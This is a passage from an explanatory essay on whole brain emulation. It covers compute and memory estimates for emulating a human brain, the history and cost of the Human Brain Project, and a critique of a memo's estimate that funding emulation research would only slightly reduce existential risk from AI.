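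AGI might then speed up the rest of the work, but some steps can't be hurried much. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least one batch to find the rules and another to check them, so this stage would take 3 to 12 months. Scanning a mouse and testing its emulation might take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human 2 to 4 more. Each step depends on the one before, so the total is 7 to 20 months, assuming billions of dollars' worth of microscopes are ready. If the mouse emulation failed, the work would take months longer. The first emulated person would therefore probably wake up at least a year after AGI, when machines could already do most mental work.

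### The hardware sum

The computing power a human emulation needs depends mostly on its synapses. In the 2025 report's five-compartment model, the computer updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. Each update takes 8 operations, so one synapse requires 80,000 operations a second.

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 = 1.36 × 10^19 operations a second

The 86 billion neurons need 3.45 million operations a second each, which adds only 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, close to the 10^19 that Kurzweil estimated for an upload by a different method. A little over 200,000 H100s could do that much arithmetic, but they could not read the data from memory fast enough. Reading 16 bytes for every synapse 10,000 times a second would take about nine million H100s.

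Nearly all of this work is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. In most of the 10,000 updates, nothing has happened at the synapse. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the previous spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

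The total arithmetic falls by a factor of about 44, not 800, because the neurons still need updating at every step. Their 3 × 10^17 is unchanged and now makes up about 95 per cent of the work. The emulation would need somewhat more arithmetic if the synapses can also learn. A few thousand H100s could run it.

But the chips also have to store every synapse, including inactive ones. With the extra data needed for learning, 170 trillion synapses take up about 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Memory therefore determines how many chips the emulation needs. The rounded figures below assume a rental price of 2 dollars per chip per hour.

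| Synapses kept | Memory in gigabytes | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3.5 million | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| All but some of the weakest | 2 million | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| A minority, the strongest | 1 million | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The middle figure of 40,000 dollars an hour is the one usually quoted, but it assumes that an emulation can do without many of its weakest synapses. No one has tested this in a detailed brain model. Weak synapses may hold recent memories that have yet to strengthen, in which case the cheaper emulation would lack them.

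### Why the speed stops near five

Adding chips speeds up an emulation only up to a point, because each step depends on the one before. A spike in one neuron may set off another neuron a moment later, so all the chips have to finish one 0.1-millisecond step and exchange their results before any of them can safely start the next. A spike lasts only about a millisecond, so much longer steps would blur it.

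To run in real time, the machine must finish each step in 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), and to run *N* times faster, it must finish each step in 100/*N* microseconds. If each of 20,000 chips simulates 4.3 million neurons, and a neuron takes 345 operations per step, each chip must do about 1.5 billion operations per step. At 130 trillion operations a second, which an H100 reaches with lower-precision arithmetic, this takes about 11 microseconds.

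| Speed-up | Time available per step | Left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None |

At a speed-up of 5, the machine has 9 microseconds in each step to deliver the spikes and synchronise 20,000 chips, which may just be possible. At 10, it would run out of time even if messages between chips were instantaneous. Doubling the number of chips would halve the 11 microseconds spent on other work but not the 9 spent on communication, so the speed-up would rise only from 5 to about 7, for twice the money. At 100, a single message to another chip and back would take up the whole step.

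Even a speed-up of 5 may be optimistic, again because of memory. Each time a spike arrives at a synapse, the chip has to read and rewrite about 64 bytes. At one spike a second for every synapse, that comes to 11 million gigabytes a second. 20,000 H100s can move a total of about 60 million gigabytes a second, which would allow a speed-up of 5.5. But chips reach their top rate only when the data are in order, and each neuron's synapses are scattered across memory. At 10 to 30 per cent of the top rate, the emulation would run at 0.5 to 1.7 times the speed of a living brain. Discarding half the synapses would double these figures.

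Real simulations have been even slower. In 2024 a group used 14,000 chips to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons, and their model ran about 120 times slower than real time.

An hour of an emulated person's thought would cost 8,000 dollars at a speed-up of 5, and 40,000 dollars at real-time speed. A highly paid professional costs about 200 dollars an hour, so Hanson's economy of copied workers couldn't start until emulation became 40 to 200 times cheaper. That would take seven to ten years if the price halved every 15 months, as the price of computing has since 2005. It would probably take longer, because the price depends on memory, which has improved more slowly.

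There would also be few emulations. One forecast put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If all of those chips were used only for emulation, they could run 2,000 emulations. At five times human speed, these would do as much thinking as 10,000 people, about the number who work at one large university.

### What could make emulations faster

These limits follow from a particular model of the neuron running on a particular kind of chip, and engineers could change both.

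Simpler neurons would reduce the arithmetic. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs at most about 4 operations per step instead of 345, so updating all the neurons would take a fraction of a microsecond. Chips could also exchange messages less often, because a signal in a real brain usually takes a millisecond or more to affect the next cell. But there would still be 170 trillion synapses, and the chips would still have to fetch the data for each spike. The virtual flies that couldn't walk also used simple neurons like these, although nobody has shown that the neurons caused the problem.

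Special hardware could remove the memory problem by storing each synapse's data beside the circuit that uses it. Neuromorphic chips, whose layout imitates networks of neurons, are built this way and compute only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point, the largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 of these machines for the neurons, but more than 1,300 for the synapses.

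BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, uses small electrical circuits that behave like neurons but run about a thousand times faster, instead of calculating each neuron's behavior step by step. Each chip has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, so a human brain would need 1.3 billion chips, and signals between them would also have to travel a thousand times faster than in a biological brain. A thousandfold speed-up is therefore physically plausible for a patch of brain, but achieving it for a whole brain would take a new industry, which would probably develop only if emulations were already very valuable.

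Distillation would use a different kind of model, an ordinary neural network. Engineers would record what an emulation, or a living brain, does in a vast number of situations and train the network to do the same. A commenter on the essay about reverse engineering proposed starting with a mouse. Cameras and sensors would follow the animal everywhere, and a network in a virtual mouse would learn to behave like it, with no need to work out what any receptor does. Distillation could greatly reduce the computation needed. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what a human brain can do, 14,000 times less than the full hardware sum.

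But a network trained only on a person's behaviour would be a simulation, like the chatbot that learned from a diary, however well it did the person's job. Training it on the activity of individual neurons would bring it closer to the original, but only an emulation could supply that data for a whole brain. Distillation would also have to capture how the person changes over the years, not just how they behave over the next few seconds. At 40,000 dollars an hour, recording an emulation for a year in real time would cost 350 million dollars.

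## The Human Brain Project: what a large simulation programme cost

Public funders have spent hundreds of millions of euros on brain simulation only once. The Human Brain Project ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and cost 607 million euros, two-thirds of it from the European Union. Its founder had said his team could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. The project did not do this, but it produced a detailed brain atlas, a research platform and more than 3,000 publications.

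### From rat cortex to a billion-euro project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project with IBM in May 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). He wanted to simulate a column of rat cortex, a tiny cylinder of tissue that some researchers regard as the cortex's basic working unit, and then scale up. His group measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of neurons sampled from many rats, rather than scanning one particular rat's brain. It then filled a virtual block of tissue with cells of the same types and used statistical rules to decide which ones to connect. In 2015 the group published a simulation of about 30,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has nearly three million times as many.

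By then Markram had promised far more, telling the TED Global conference in Oxford in July 2009 that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years". Fildes, in *Artificial brain ’10 years away’*, reported for the BBC that Markram expected such a brain to help find treatments for mental illness. Markram also said that if the team succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED to give a talk.

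A year later the European Commission called for proposals for "flagships", ten-year technology projects costing about a billion euros each. Markram's Human Brain Project won in January 2013, alongside a project on graphene. CINECA's *HUMAN BRAIN PROJECT funded by the EC as flagship project* quotes the Commission's vice-president, Neelie Kroes, as saying that Europe's position as a knowledge superpower "depends on thinking the unthinkable". In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubts that the project would have won without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

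The official aims were vaguer than Markram's talk, and none involved copying a particular person. The project aimed to understand the brain and its diseases and "ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities", according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The first phase consisted mainly of building six computing platforms for tasks such as simulating brains, sharing medical data and controlling robots.

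### The revolt of 2014

In the spring of 2014, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee revised the plan for the project's main phase. They cut the research on cognition and dropped all work on monkeys. The project lost 18 laboratories as a result of the cognition cut. On 7 July, 154 neuroscientists sent the Commission a letter of protest, and by September more than 750 had signed it. The signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that autumn, and Winfried Denk and Moritz Helmstaedter, two pioneers of connectome mapping.

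The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) criticised the project as too narrow and badly governed, and demanded a transparent review. If that failed, it called on the Commission and the member states to give the money to individual researchers instead. Its signatories also threatened not to apply for the "partnering projects" that were supposed to bring in about half the budget.

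Frégnac and Laurent, who had both originally joined the project, set out the scientific objection in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014). They argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless measurements constrain it and researchers use it to test a precise hypothesis. Neuroscientists had no detailed connectome to guide the wiring and no common format for their data, and the project had not formulated any biological hypotheses. Building a huge database for simulations without experiments to correct them therefore seemed "a waste of time and money". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton complained that the project's members had no idea how to get such a large system to learn.

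Frégnac and Laurent also asked why the Commission had given control over so much money to one institution and three scientists, two of whom worked there. The graphene flagship, funded through the same competition, had the leaders of all its subprojects on its executive board and caused little controversy. Spending a billion euros on one subject therefore does not inevitably lead to such disputes.

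The project's members said they were saddened by a letter that "divides, rather than unifies, our efforts to understand the brain", according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. They insisted that cognition would become a major part of the work once the platforms existed. But in September 2014 the directors agreed to mediation. According to the Commission's final evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the 27 mediators recommended that the project choose a few concrete goals it could reach in the time available, bring back cognitive research, open part of its budget to outsiders and describe its mission accurately. In February 2015 the board voted to dissolve Markram's executive committee, and a larger board took over. In Markram's view, some neuroscientists were "not ready to be united under a single vision".

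The project then focused mainly on building research infrastructure. It opened its six platforms in 2016, and in its last three years it combined them into EBRAINS, an online service that gives researchers brain data, atlases, simulation software and access to supercomputers. The project's funding ended in September 2023. The Commission had turned down a request for 38 million euros to keep EBRAINS running, but it let the team apply again and granted the money in January 2024. Blue Brain closed in December 2024, after more than nineteen years.

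### Planned and actual cost

The project's framework agreement planned for 1,019 million euros, of which the European Commission was to provide only about half. News reports usually, and wrongly, called the project a billion-euro EU grant.

| Source | Planned, million euros | Received, million euros |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 500 | 406 |
| National, private and partner money | 519 | 201 |
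| Total | 1,019 | 607 |

The EU paid its share in stages, starting with 54 million euros for the first phase. The second grant, for 2016 to 2018, was 89 million euros, according to Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission*. Grants of 88 million and 150 million followed, plus 25 million for computing services. Pipa and colleagues describe all 607 million euros as EU funding, but the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* lists the same figure as "including partner contributions".

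The EU paid about four-fifths of what it had planned, while the other funders together paid about two-fifths of their planned share. Frégnac and Laurent had predicted this weakness. Researchers were supposed to win money from their own national funders and then be selected by the project's management, on terms the management set. Frégnac and Laurent asked why anyone would want to join on those terms.

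### What it delivered

| Aim | Position at the end |
|---|---|
| Simulate a whole human brain, cell by cell | Not achieved |
| Build a shared platform for brain research | EBRAINS, with about 160 tools and more than 1,000 datasets |
| Improve treatment of brain disease | A clinical trial in epilepsy, with results still to come in July 2024 |
| Share hospital data across Europe | A working platform that few people used |
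| Build brain-like computers | Two existing machines opened to outside researchers, and second versions of both |
| Give robots brain-like control | A software platform and a few demonstrations |

The best-known product is the Human Brain Atlas, with maps of about 200 regions. To make it, researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and photographed them. They used several brains, so the atlas also shows how much a region's position varies from person to person. It has helped them identify six previously unknown areas of the prefrontal cortex. But nobody could use the atlas to wire up an emulation, because tracing the connections between neurons takes detail more than a thousand times finer than those slices.

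The project's most promising medical work used software called The Virtual Brain. It treats each brain region as a single unit with an average level of activity, and takes the links between regions from scans of the patient. Doctors can then simulate a seizure and estimate where it starts before they decide what tissue to remove. The EPINOV trial recruited 356 people with epilepsy to test whether this makes surgery more successful. The method could be very valuable to patients, but a model that averages activity over whole regions is far too coarse to preserve anyone's memories.

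Researchers built a cell-level model of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about five million neurons and 40 billion synapses. A whole brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons. Pipa and colleagues add that supercomputers typically take several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network in this much detail. At five minutes per second, a day of learning would take 300 days to simulate. They conclude that research on learning and development, which take hours and days, is still beyond current computers.

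The project counted 3,137 publications by September 2023, including 2,252 journal articles. The average cost was about 190,000 euros per publication, but this is a very crude figure because much of the money paid for computers and software. The project also produced 12 new companies, working on technologies such as implants that give blind people some vision. EBRAINS had 8,475 users at about 1,500 institutions, but Pipa and colleagues warn that this figure may include people who logged in only once.

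Frégnac, who stayed in the project, told Nature in 2023, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a physicist who had left after signing the letter, said he would expect a ten-year project to produce a conceptual breakthrough, and this one had not. The final evaluation is much more favourable and credits the project with a "transformative impact" on several fields. Yet its detailed chapters describe the work on brain-inspired AI as fragmented and the robotics as poorly connected to the brain models. Because the five evaluators had already taken part in the Commission's regular reviews of the project, their general praise deserves some caution and their criticisms are more believable.

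### What else the money could have bought

The signatories wanted the money to go through the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists to pursue their own ideas. Its mid-career grants are worth up to two million euros over five years, so the EU's 406 million euros would have paid for about 200 of them. Those grants would have greatly expanded European neuroscience, and they would probably have been more productive than the Human Brain Project because each group would have had a question to answer.

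But most of this money was never available for neuroscience. The flagships belonged to a programme for future information technology, and if the Human Brain Project had lost, another technology project would probably have won. The other finalists included plans for robot companions and for computer models of medical patients. Frégnac and Laurent acknowledge in their supplementary notes that the programme existed to support computing. Zach Mainen, one of the leading critics, called the project "a narrowly focused information computing technology effort" in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*. If he was right, the project was disappointing as neuroscience, but the argument that it took EU money away from brain research is weaker.

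A more realistic alternative is the kind of joint project between neuroscientists and engineers that the same programme had already funded for ten years. Each project received up to 12 million euros over four years, so the EU's contribution would have paid for more than 30 of them. One had produced BrainScaleS, the fast brain-like hardware that the Human Brain Project later developed further. Smaller projects could also have ended after four years if they were going badly.

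The argument that the project took money from neuroscience is stronger for the other 201 million euros. This partnering money was supposed to come largely from national funding bodies, which also pay for ordinary brain research. Without the project, at least some of it would probably have gone to other neuroscientists.

The project may also have increased total spending on brain research. Frégnac and Laurent thought it ironic that Europe's apparent generosity had spurred the United States and China to start well-funded brain programmes. President Obama announced the American one in April 2013, three months after the Human Brain Project won its funding. However, American neuroscientists had published a proposal for it the year before, so the programme might well have happened anyway.

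For anyone who wants emulations, connectome mapping is the most informative comparison. In 2016 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began a programme called MICrONS with about 100 million dollars. Its scientists recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of a living mouse's brain while it watched videos. They then sliced that tissue and mapped about half a billion synapses, compared with 1,700 in the map that Miller cited in 2015. Other groups mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly, which made the Berkeley model possible.

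The Human Brain Project spent several times as much as MICrONS and produced nothing comparable for emulation. This judgment relies only partly on hindsight, since Frégnac and Laurent had named the missing connectome as a reason not to start large simulations. But mapping became much faster partly because of AI tools for tracing neurons, which few people could have counted on in 2013. The project's critics also asked for broad research grants, and only a small part of that money would have gone to connectomes.

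### What the defenders say

The project said in 2014 that the simulated brain was a target and that the benefits would come from the technology needed to reach it. John Ngai, who directs the American brain programme, makes a similar case. He told Nature that big science "is not always about moonshots", especially when nobody knows the right steps. He also called EBRAINS a valuable tool that other platforms don't match in scale. Thomas Skordas of the European Commission pointed out that hardly anyone in 2013 believed supercomputers could simulate the brain's workings.

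Pipa and colleagues also argue that only a flagship could have brought so many disciplines together. Neuroscientists had long worked in separate specialities with incompatible data, and fixing this is dull work that rarely wins research grants. This is the best argument for the project. EBRAINS now has more than 10,000 users, and if it becomes the place where neuroscientists routinely share data, it could repay a good part of the project's cost.

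But the argument doesn't justify the original promise. A project that set out to build a shared database could have hired different people and chosen its data more carefully. It might also have avoided the revolt, which led it to lose its leadership, many laboratories and probably some of the partners' money.

Supporters also compared the Human Brain Project with the Human Genome Project, which biologists criticised at first and later came to value. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal. Its scientists had to read about three billion letters of DNA and could count how many they had finished. Nobody could say what fraction of "understanding the brain" the brain project had completed.

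### What the case means for uploading

Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project were trying to simulate a typical brain built from averages, so even complete success would not have uploaded anyone. A typical brain would have no memories and would have to learn everything, as a baby does. It would therefore need the rules of plasticity from the start, whereas an upload with fixed synapses could at least begin with an adult's knowledge.

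The failure therefore counts most heavily against plans to simulate first and fill in the biology later. It also counts against Kurzweil's expectation that simulating brain regions would produce a theory of intelligence by 2029, since in ten years the project's 500 researchers produced many useful models but no such theory. It is also a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a simulated human brain in ten years. Markram's deadline passed in 2019, and Schons's rough estimate for a first human emulation is now the late 2040s.

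The Human Brain Project is weaker evidence against plans that begin with a scan. It never tried to map a whole brain synapse by synapse, even a small one, so its failure doesn't show that such a map would be useless. Minsky correctly predicted that the project would fail, but he expected it to map connections, and it mapped very few. It didn't cause the AI winter he feared, although Frégnac warned in 2023 that neuroscience might have a winter of its own if nobody evaluated flagship projects honestly.

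The project was also not a full test of brain simulation, because it got three-fifths of its planned budget and gave up its most ambitious goal early on. The full budget would still have been far too small to emulate a human brain, given Schons's estimate that a convincing mouse emulation alone would cost about a billion dollars, even after success with a fly. Supporters could argue, though, that a determined attempt would have gone further than the project did.

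Hinton's objection to the project also applies to plans that start with a scan, because a scan doesn't show how synapses change. But a funder could test these plans cheaply by refusing to pay for a mouse emulation until somebody had emulated a worm or a fly that learns. If the approach failed at that stage, the funder would lose tens of millions rather than hundreds of millions.

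## A test of whether to spend 100 million dollars on emulation now

Emulating an insect or a fish larva before trying anything larger would cost about 100 million dollars. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) itemises a budget for an animal with up to a million neurons. A first wiring map with molecular labels would cost 1 million. Recording the whole brains of 50 animals while disturbing their activity would cost 25 million, and mapping 50 brains would cost another 50 million. A virtual body and experiments on the chemicals that alter activity across the brain would together cost 10 million, and the rest is a reserve. Schons expects the work to take three to eight years.

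In the budget, Schons puts a question mark instead of a figure for finding out how connections grow and disappear, beyond what the recordings happen to show. So 100 million dollars might buy an emulated fly that behaves well for a short time, but nobody knows how much one that learns would cost.

The April 2026 memo that divided emulation into scanning and functionalization estimates how much spending 100 million dollars on emulation would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. It assumes that a funder spends the money before the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. It concludes that this is probably not cost-effective. Most of the inputs are guesses, but the calculation is short enough for anyone to redo with other numbers.

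### How much time the money saves

The memo assumes that AGI comes first and that a human emulation then takes about a year, because somebody still has to grow neurons in dishes and scan brains. On these assumptions, money spent now can help only by shortening that year. Most research done before AGI wouldn't shorten it, because AGI could redo the intellectual work much faster. The memo roughly estimates how many months the whole field's work would save, then credits the new 100 million dollars with a portion of those months equal to its share of total spending.

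| AGI arrives in | Other spending by then | Share of the new $100 million | Months the whole field saves | Months the $100 million saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

If AGI is ten years away, for example, the new money is about 15 per cent of the total, and 15 per cent of two months is 0.3 months, or nine days. With a longer wait, researchers have more time to produce something useful, but other funders also have more time to pay for it.

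The three-month figure in the last row looks low. Three billion dollars is three times Schons's estimate for a convincing mouse emulation. A team whose emulated mouse could learn would already have found many of the rules for synapses and tested its methods on a mammal. By the memo's own schedule, those two stages would otherwise take 5 to 16 months after AGI.

### When nine days could matter

Without a halt to AI development, getting emulations nine days earlier would make no difference, because they would be competing with AI systems that cost far less and kept improving. The memo therefore assumes a worldwide halt, during which copies of trusted people could do safety work that living people and existing AI could not do as cheaply. The money helps only if the halt ends in the nine days between the earlier arrival date and the later one. If the halt is stable, the emulations arrive eventually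 and nine days hardly matter, and if it ends within weeks, they arrive too late either way.

Suppose the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and emulations take *T* months to build. The halt survives for *T* months with probability e^(−*hT*), where e is about 2.718. The chance that it then collapses within a short further time Δ is about *h*Δ. The chance *V* that it ends in the gap is therefore

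*V* = Δ × *h* × e^(−*hT*)

A larger *h* makes a collapse in the gap more likely if the halt gets that far, but it also makes the halt less likely to get that far. The slope of *V* shows where the two effects balance:

d*V*/d*h* = Δ × e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *hT*)

The slope is zero at *h* = 1/*T*, when the expected length of the halt equals the time needed to build the emulations. Putting this back into the formula gives the largest possible benefit:

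*V* = Δ / (e*T*) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) = 0.92 per cent

| Expected length of the halt | Chance that it ends in the nine-day gap |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.18% |
| 6 months | 0.68% |
| 1 year | 0.92% |
| 2 years | 0.76% |
| 5 years | 0.41% |
| 10 years | 0.23% |

The memo uses 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. But the formula gives a higher figure for any halt expected to last between about four months and seven years, so 0.3 per cent is on the low side. Correcting it could at most triple the result.

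However, emulations also need time to do their safety work. If they took a year to build and then needed four years to accomplish anything, *T* would be 60 months and the largest possible benefit would fall to 0.18 per cent.

The largest possible benefit depends only on Δ/*T*, the share of the total time that the money saves. A halt could also begin before AGI, when the builders would have much less help from AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that emulation would then take 20 years and that spending 100 million dollars now would save one of them. The share saved would be 5 per cent instead of 2.5, and the largest possible benefit would double to 1.8 per cent. The emulations would also compete with weaker AI systems. The memo does not consider an early halt, although it is probably the best case for investing now.

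### The result and the bar

The remaining steps are multiplications and one division.

| Step | Memo's figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the halt ends in the gap | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Chance that emulations are useful for safety | 10% | 0.03% |
| Chance of a worldwide halt, if they are useful | 10% | 0.003% |
| Reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time | 1,000 basis points | 0.03 basis points |
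| Cost | $0.1 billion | 0.3 basis points per billion dollars |

A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so the 1,000 basis points at stake mean that emulations arriving in time would cut existential risk by ten percentage points, for example from 30 per cent to 20. The memo calls this figure generous. Spending the 100 million dollars would reduce existential risk by 0.03 basis points, or three chances in a million.

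The memo compares the result with a "bar" for good spending but doesn't specify it. It says a 10 million dollar grant, at 1.5 basis points per billion, could be above the bar, while one of 100 million, at 0.3, is probably not cost-effective. A bar of about 1 basis point per billion would fit both statements.

This is a very demanding standard. If the risk is extinction, a three-in-a-million chance of saving the 8 billion people now alive is worth about 24,000 lives, at roughly 4,000 dollars each. That is similar to the best malaria charities, which spend a few thousand dollars per life saved. At 1 basis point per billion, a life would cost about 1,200 dollars. The memo's verdict therefore implies that other ways of reducing existential risk are even cheaper, which may be true, but the memo doesn't compare emulation with any of them. The emulation estimate also comes from multiplying guesses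 rather than from trials that counted deaths, as the malaria figures do.

### Which guess decides the verdict

Doubling any one of the memo's figures doubles the result. The table changes one figure at a time and gives results in basis points per billion dollars.

| Figure changed | Memo's value | Lower value and result | Higher value and result | Value that gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations are useful | 10% | 2%: 0.06 | 50%: 1.5 | 33% |
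| Worldwide halt | 10% | 2%: 0.06 | 50%: 1.5 | 33% |
| Time saved | 0.3 months | 0.1 months: 0.1 | 3 months: 3 | 1 month |
| Halt ends in the nine-day gap | 0.3% | 0.1%: 0.1 | 0.92%: 0.92 | 1%, above the maximum |
| Risk at stake, in basis points | 1,000 | 200: 0.06 | 3,000: 0.9 | 3,300 |

A one-in-three chance that emulations are useful is hard to defend because the first ones would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour and run at most about five times as fast as a person. A one-in-three chance of a worldwide halt is also hard to defend. Getting every country to stop would be much harder than achieving the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now want.

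To pass this test, the spending would have to save an average of one month rather than nine days, and a single laboratory success could save more than that. If a million measurements on neurons in dishes were enough to find the rules of learning, 100 million dollars would pay for them, and builders could skip much of the 3 to 12 months that this stage would otherwise take after AGI. A 17 per cent chance of saving six months would save about one month on average.

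The memo argues that this stage can't meaningfully be done in advance. Hardly anyone is working on it, it may need AI that is already close to AGI, and a million measurements may be far too few. These are good reasons to expect failure, but a 5 per cent chance of saving six months would account for the memo's entire 0.3 months. Its verdict therefore depends mainly on how likely researchers are to find the rules of learning before AGI does. A funder can influence those odds by choosing what to pay for. For instance, a map of a mouse brain might save no time if it lacked molecular labels that builders later needed.

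Several smaller errors could together matter as much as one large one. Doubling the chance of usefulness, the chance of a halt and the time saved raises the result to 2.4, and halving all three lowers it to about 0.04. With inputs this uncertain, the calculation is more useful for choosing what to investigate next than for deciding whether to make a grant.

No one who replied to the memo tested its numbers. One commenter agreed that emulation was a bad investment of time and money, but thought hardly anyone was reading the memo because it didn't explain at the top how its writer had used AI. The writer then added a note saying that the ideas were their own and that the AI model Claude had written most of the appendices.

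### Ten million, a hundred million or a billion

The memo also estimates the effects of smaller and larger grants. The last column below shows what each grant achieves beyond the next smaller one.

| Grant | Months saved | Basis points per billion, whole grant | Basis points per billion, extra money only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $100 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

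By these figures, the first 10 million dollars does as much good as the next 90 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests uses for grants of roughly that size, including a complete programme on the worm *C. elegans*, recording and scanning 5 to 20 insects, and exploratory work on plasticity. The plasticity work is the most relevant to the guess that decides the memo's verdict.

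Emulation research probably receives only a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A billion dollars over five years would add 200 million a year. If half of that went to salaries of 150,000 dollars, the figure Schons uses in budgets for brain maps, it would employ almost 670 people, more than the whole field has now.

Schons thinks the work requires people with years of practice. Money can't produce them quickly, and new laboratories also take years to build. The memo predicts that even a billion dollars would have almost no useful effect if AGI arrives within five years.

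The US BRAIN Initiative shows how fast a well-supported field can grow. *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025) reports that the initiative's budget rose from 100 million dollars at its launch in 2013 to about 680 million in 2023, or roughly 21 per cent a year. At that rate, a field spending 30 million dollars a year would need about ten years to reach 200 million. But the BRAIN Initiative could recruit from all of neuroscience, whereas emulation needs people with a rarer combination of skills.

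A project can spend money faster on equipment than on staff. Schons's guide puts the up-front cost of infrastructure for mapping mouse brains at 150 to 250 million dollars. But a project that buys this equipment before the methods are ready might buy the wrong microscopes.

A private funder could probably recruit some experienced people who would not have been available a few years ago, because public funding for neuroscience has fallen. The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell to 321 million dollars in 2025, and The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* (2025) reports the wider decline at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025), 33 neuroscientists said they got about 60 percent of their funding from governments.

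Zanichelli and colleagues recommend specialised startups and focused research organisations, which are independent teams set up to build a particular tool or dataset. They think both need reliable long-term funding. A billion dollars promised over 20 years would suit them much better than the same sum over three, but by the memo's estimate, much of that money would arrive after AGI.

### Three figures for neuroscience spending

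The memo gives three figures for yearly world spending on the relevant basic neuroscience: 0.5 billion, 1 to 2 billion, and 2 to 4 billion dollars. The first is from *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* and is an average over the past 20 years. Elsewhere, Schons estimates 8 billion dollars over ten years, or 0.8 billion a year.

Both averages look too low for spending today. Mesa found that the NIH alone spent 10.5 billion dollars on neuroscience in 2024, up from 4.2 billion in 2008. That total includes much more than basic research. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) explains that its categories also cover clinical trials, health services and social research. But even if only a tenth of the money went to basic neuroscience, the NIH would be spending about a billion dollars a year on it. A world total of 1 to 4 billion is therefore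 more believable than 0.5 billion.

Correcting the figure would not change the result of 0.3 basis points per billion, because the calculation uses only spending on emulation itself. The wider figure is necessary for the memo's separate estimate of whether emulation research would speed up AI.

### Benefits outside the calculation

The calculation counts only reductions in existential risk around the arrival of AGI. Schons first became interested in emulation for similar reasons but is now less sure that it would make AI safer, and thinks its other benefits may be greater. Researchers could use a good brain model to choose which neurons a treatment for mental illness should target before trying it on a patient. Insect models might also be valuable, since honeybees affect 5 to 8 per cent of world crop production, and mosquitoes spread malaria and dengue.

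Schons cites an estimate that the Human Genome Project returned 140 times its cost to the economy. This shows how valuable a large biological dataset can be, but that return is a poor guide to the average project, as the Human Brain Project illustrates.

Medical benefits would have to be large to match the 24,000 lives implied by the memo's result. A treatment that prevented 10,000 deaths a year, for example, would have to arrive almost two and a half years earlier because of the research. One fly emulation seems unlikely to speed up a treatment that much, but a discovery about how memory works plausibly could if it helped many laboratories at once.

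On the memo's schedule, benefits that require a human emulation would come after AGI, so spending 100 million dollars would bring them forward by only nine days. These benefits include life extension and most uses of emulated people in the longer future, such as consulting them about what humanity should value. Nine days can matter a great deal for life extension, since about 1.5 million people die in that time. But uploading could save hardly any of them at first, because the proposed 16,000 microscopes would take a year to scan one brain.

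Knowledge from flies and mice could arrive much sooner, and it would be useful even if nobody ever emulated a person. If AGI is 20 years away, scientists could use a good fly emulation for more than a decade before AGI arrives, while the memo's estimate of the time saved falls to three days. The case for spending the money then rests almost entirely on science and medicine. A foundation that funds brain research could therefore reasonably approve the 100-million-dollar project that a foundation concerned only with existential risk would turn down.

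The result also leaves out possible harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial progress on emulation would probably speed up AI, and even a small speedup could cancel out a benefit of three chances in a million.

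## Speeding up emulation research to make AI safer, and the charge that it does harm

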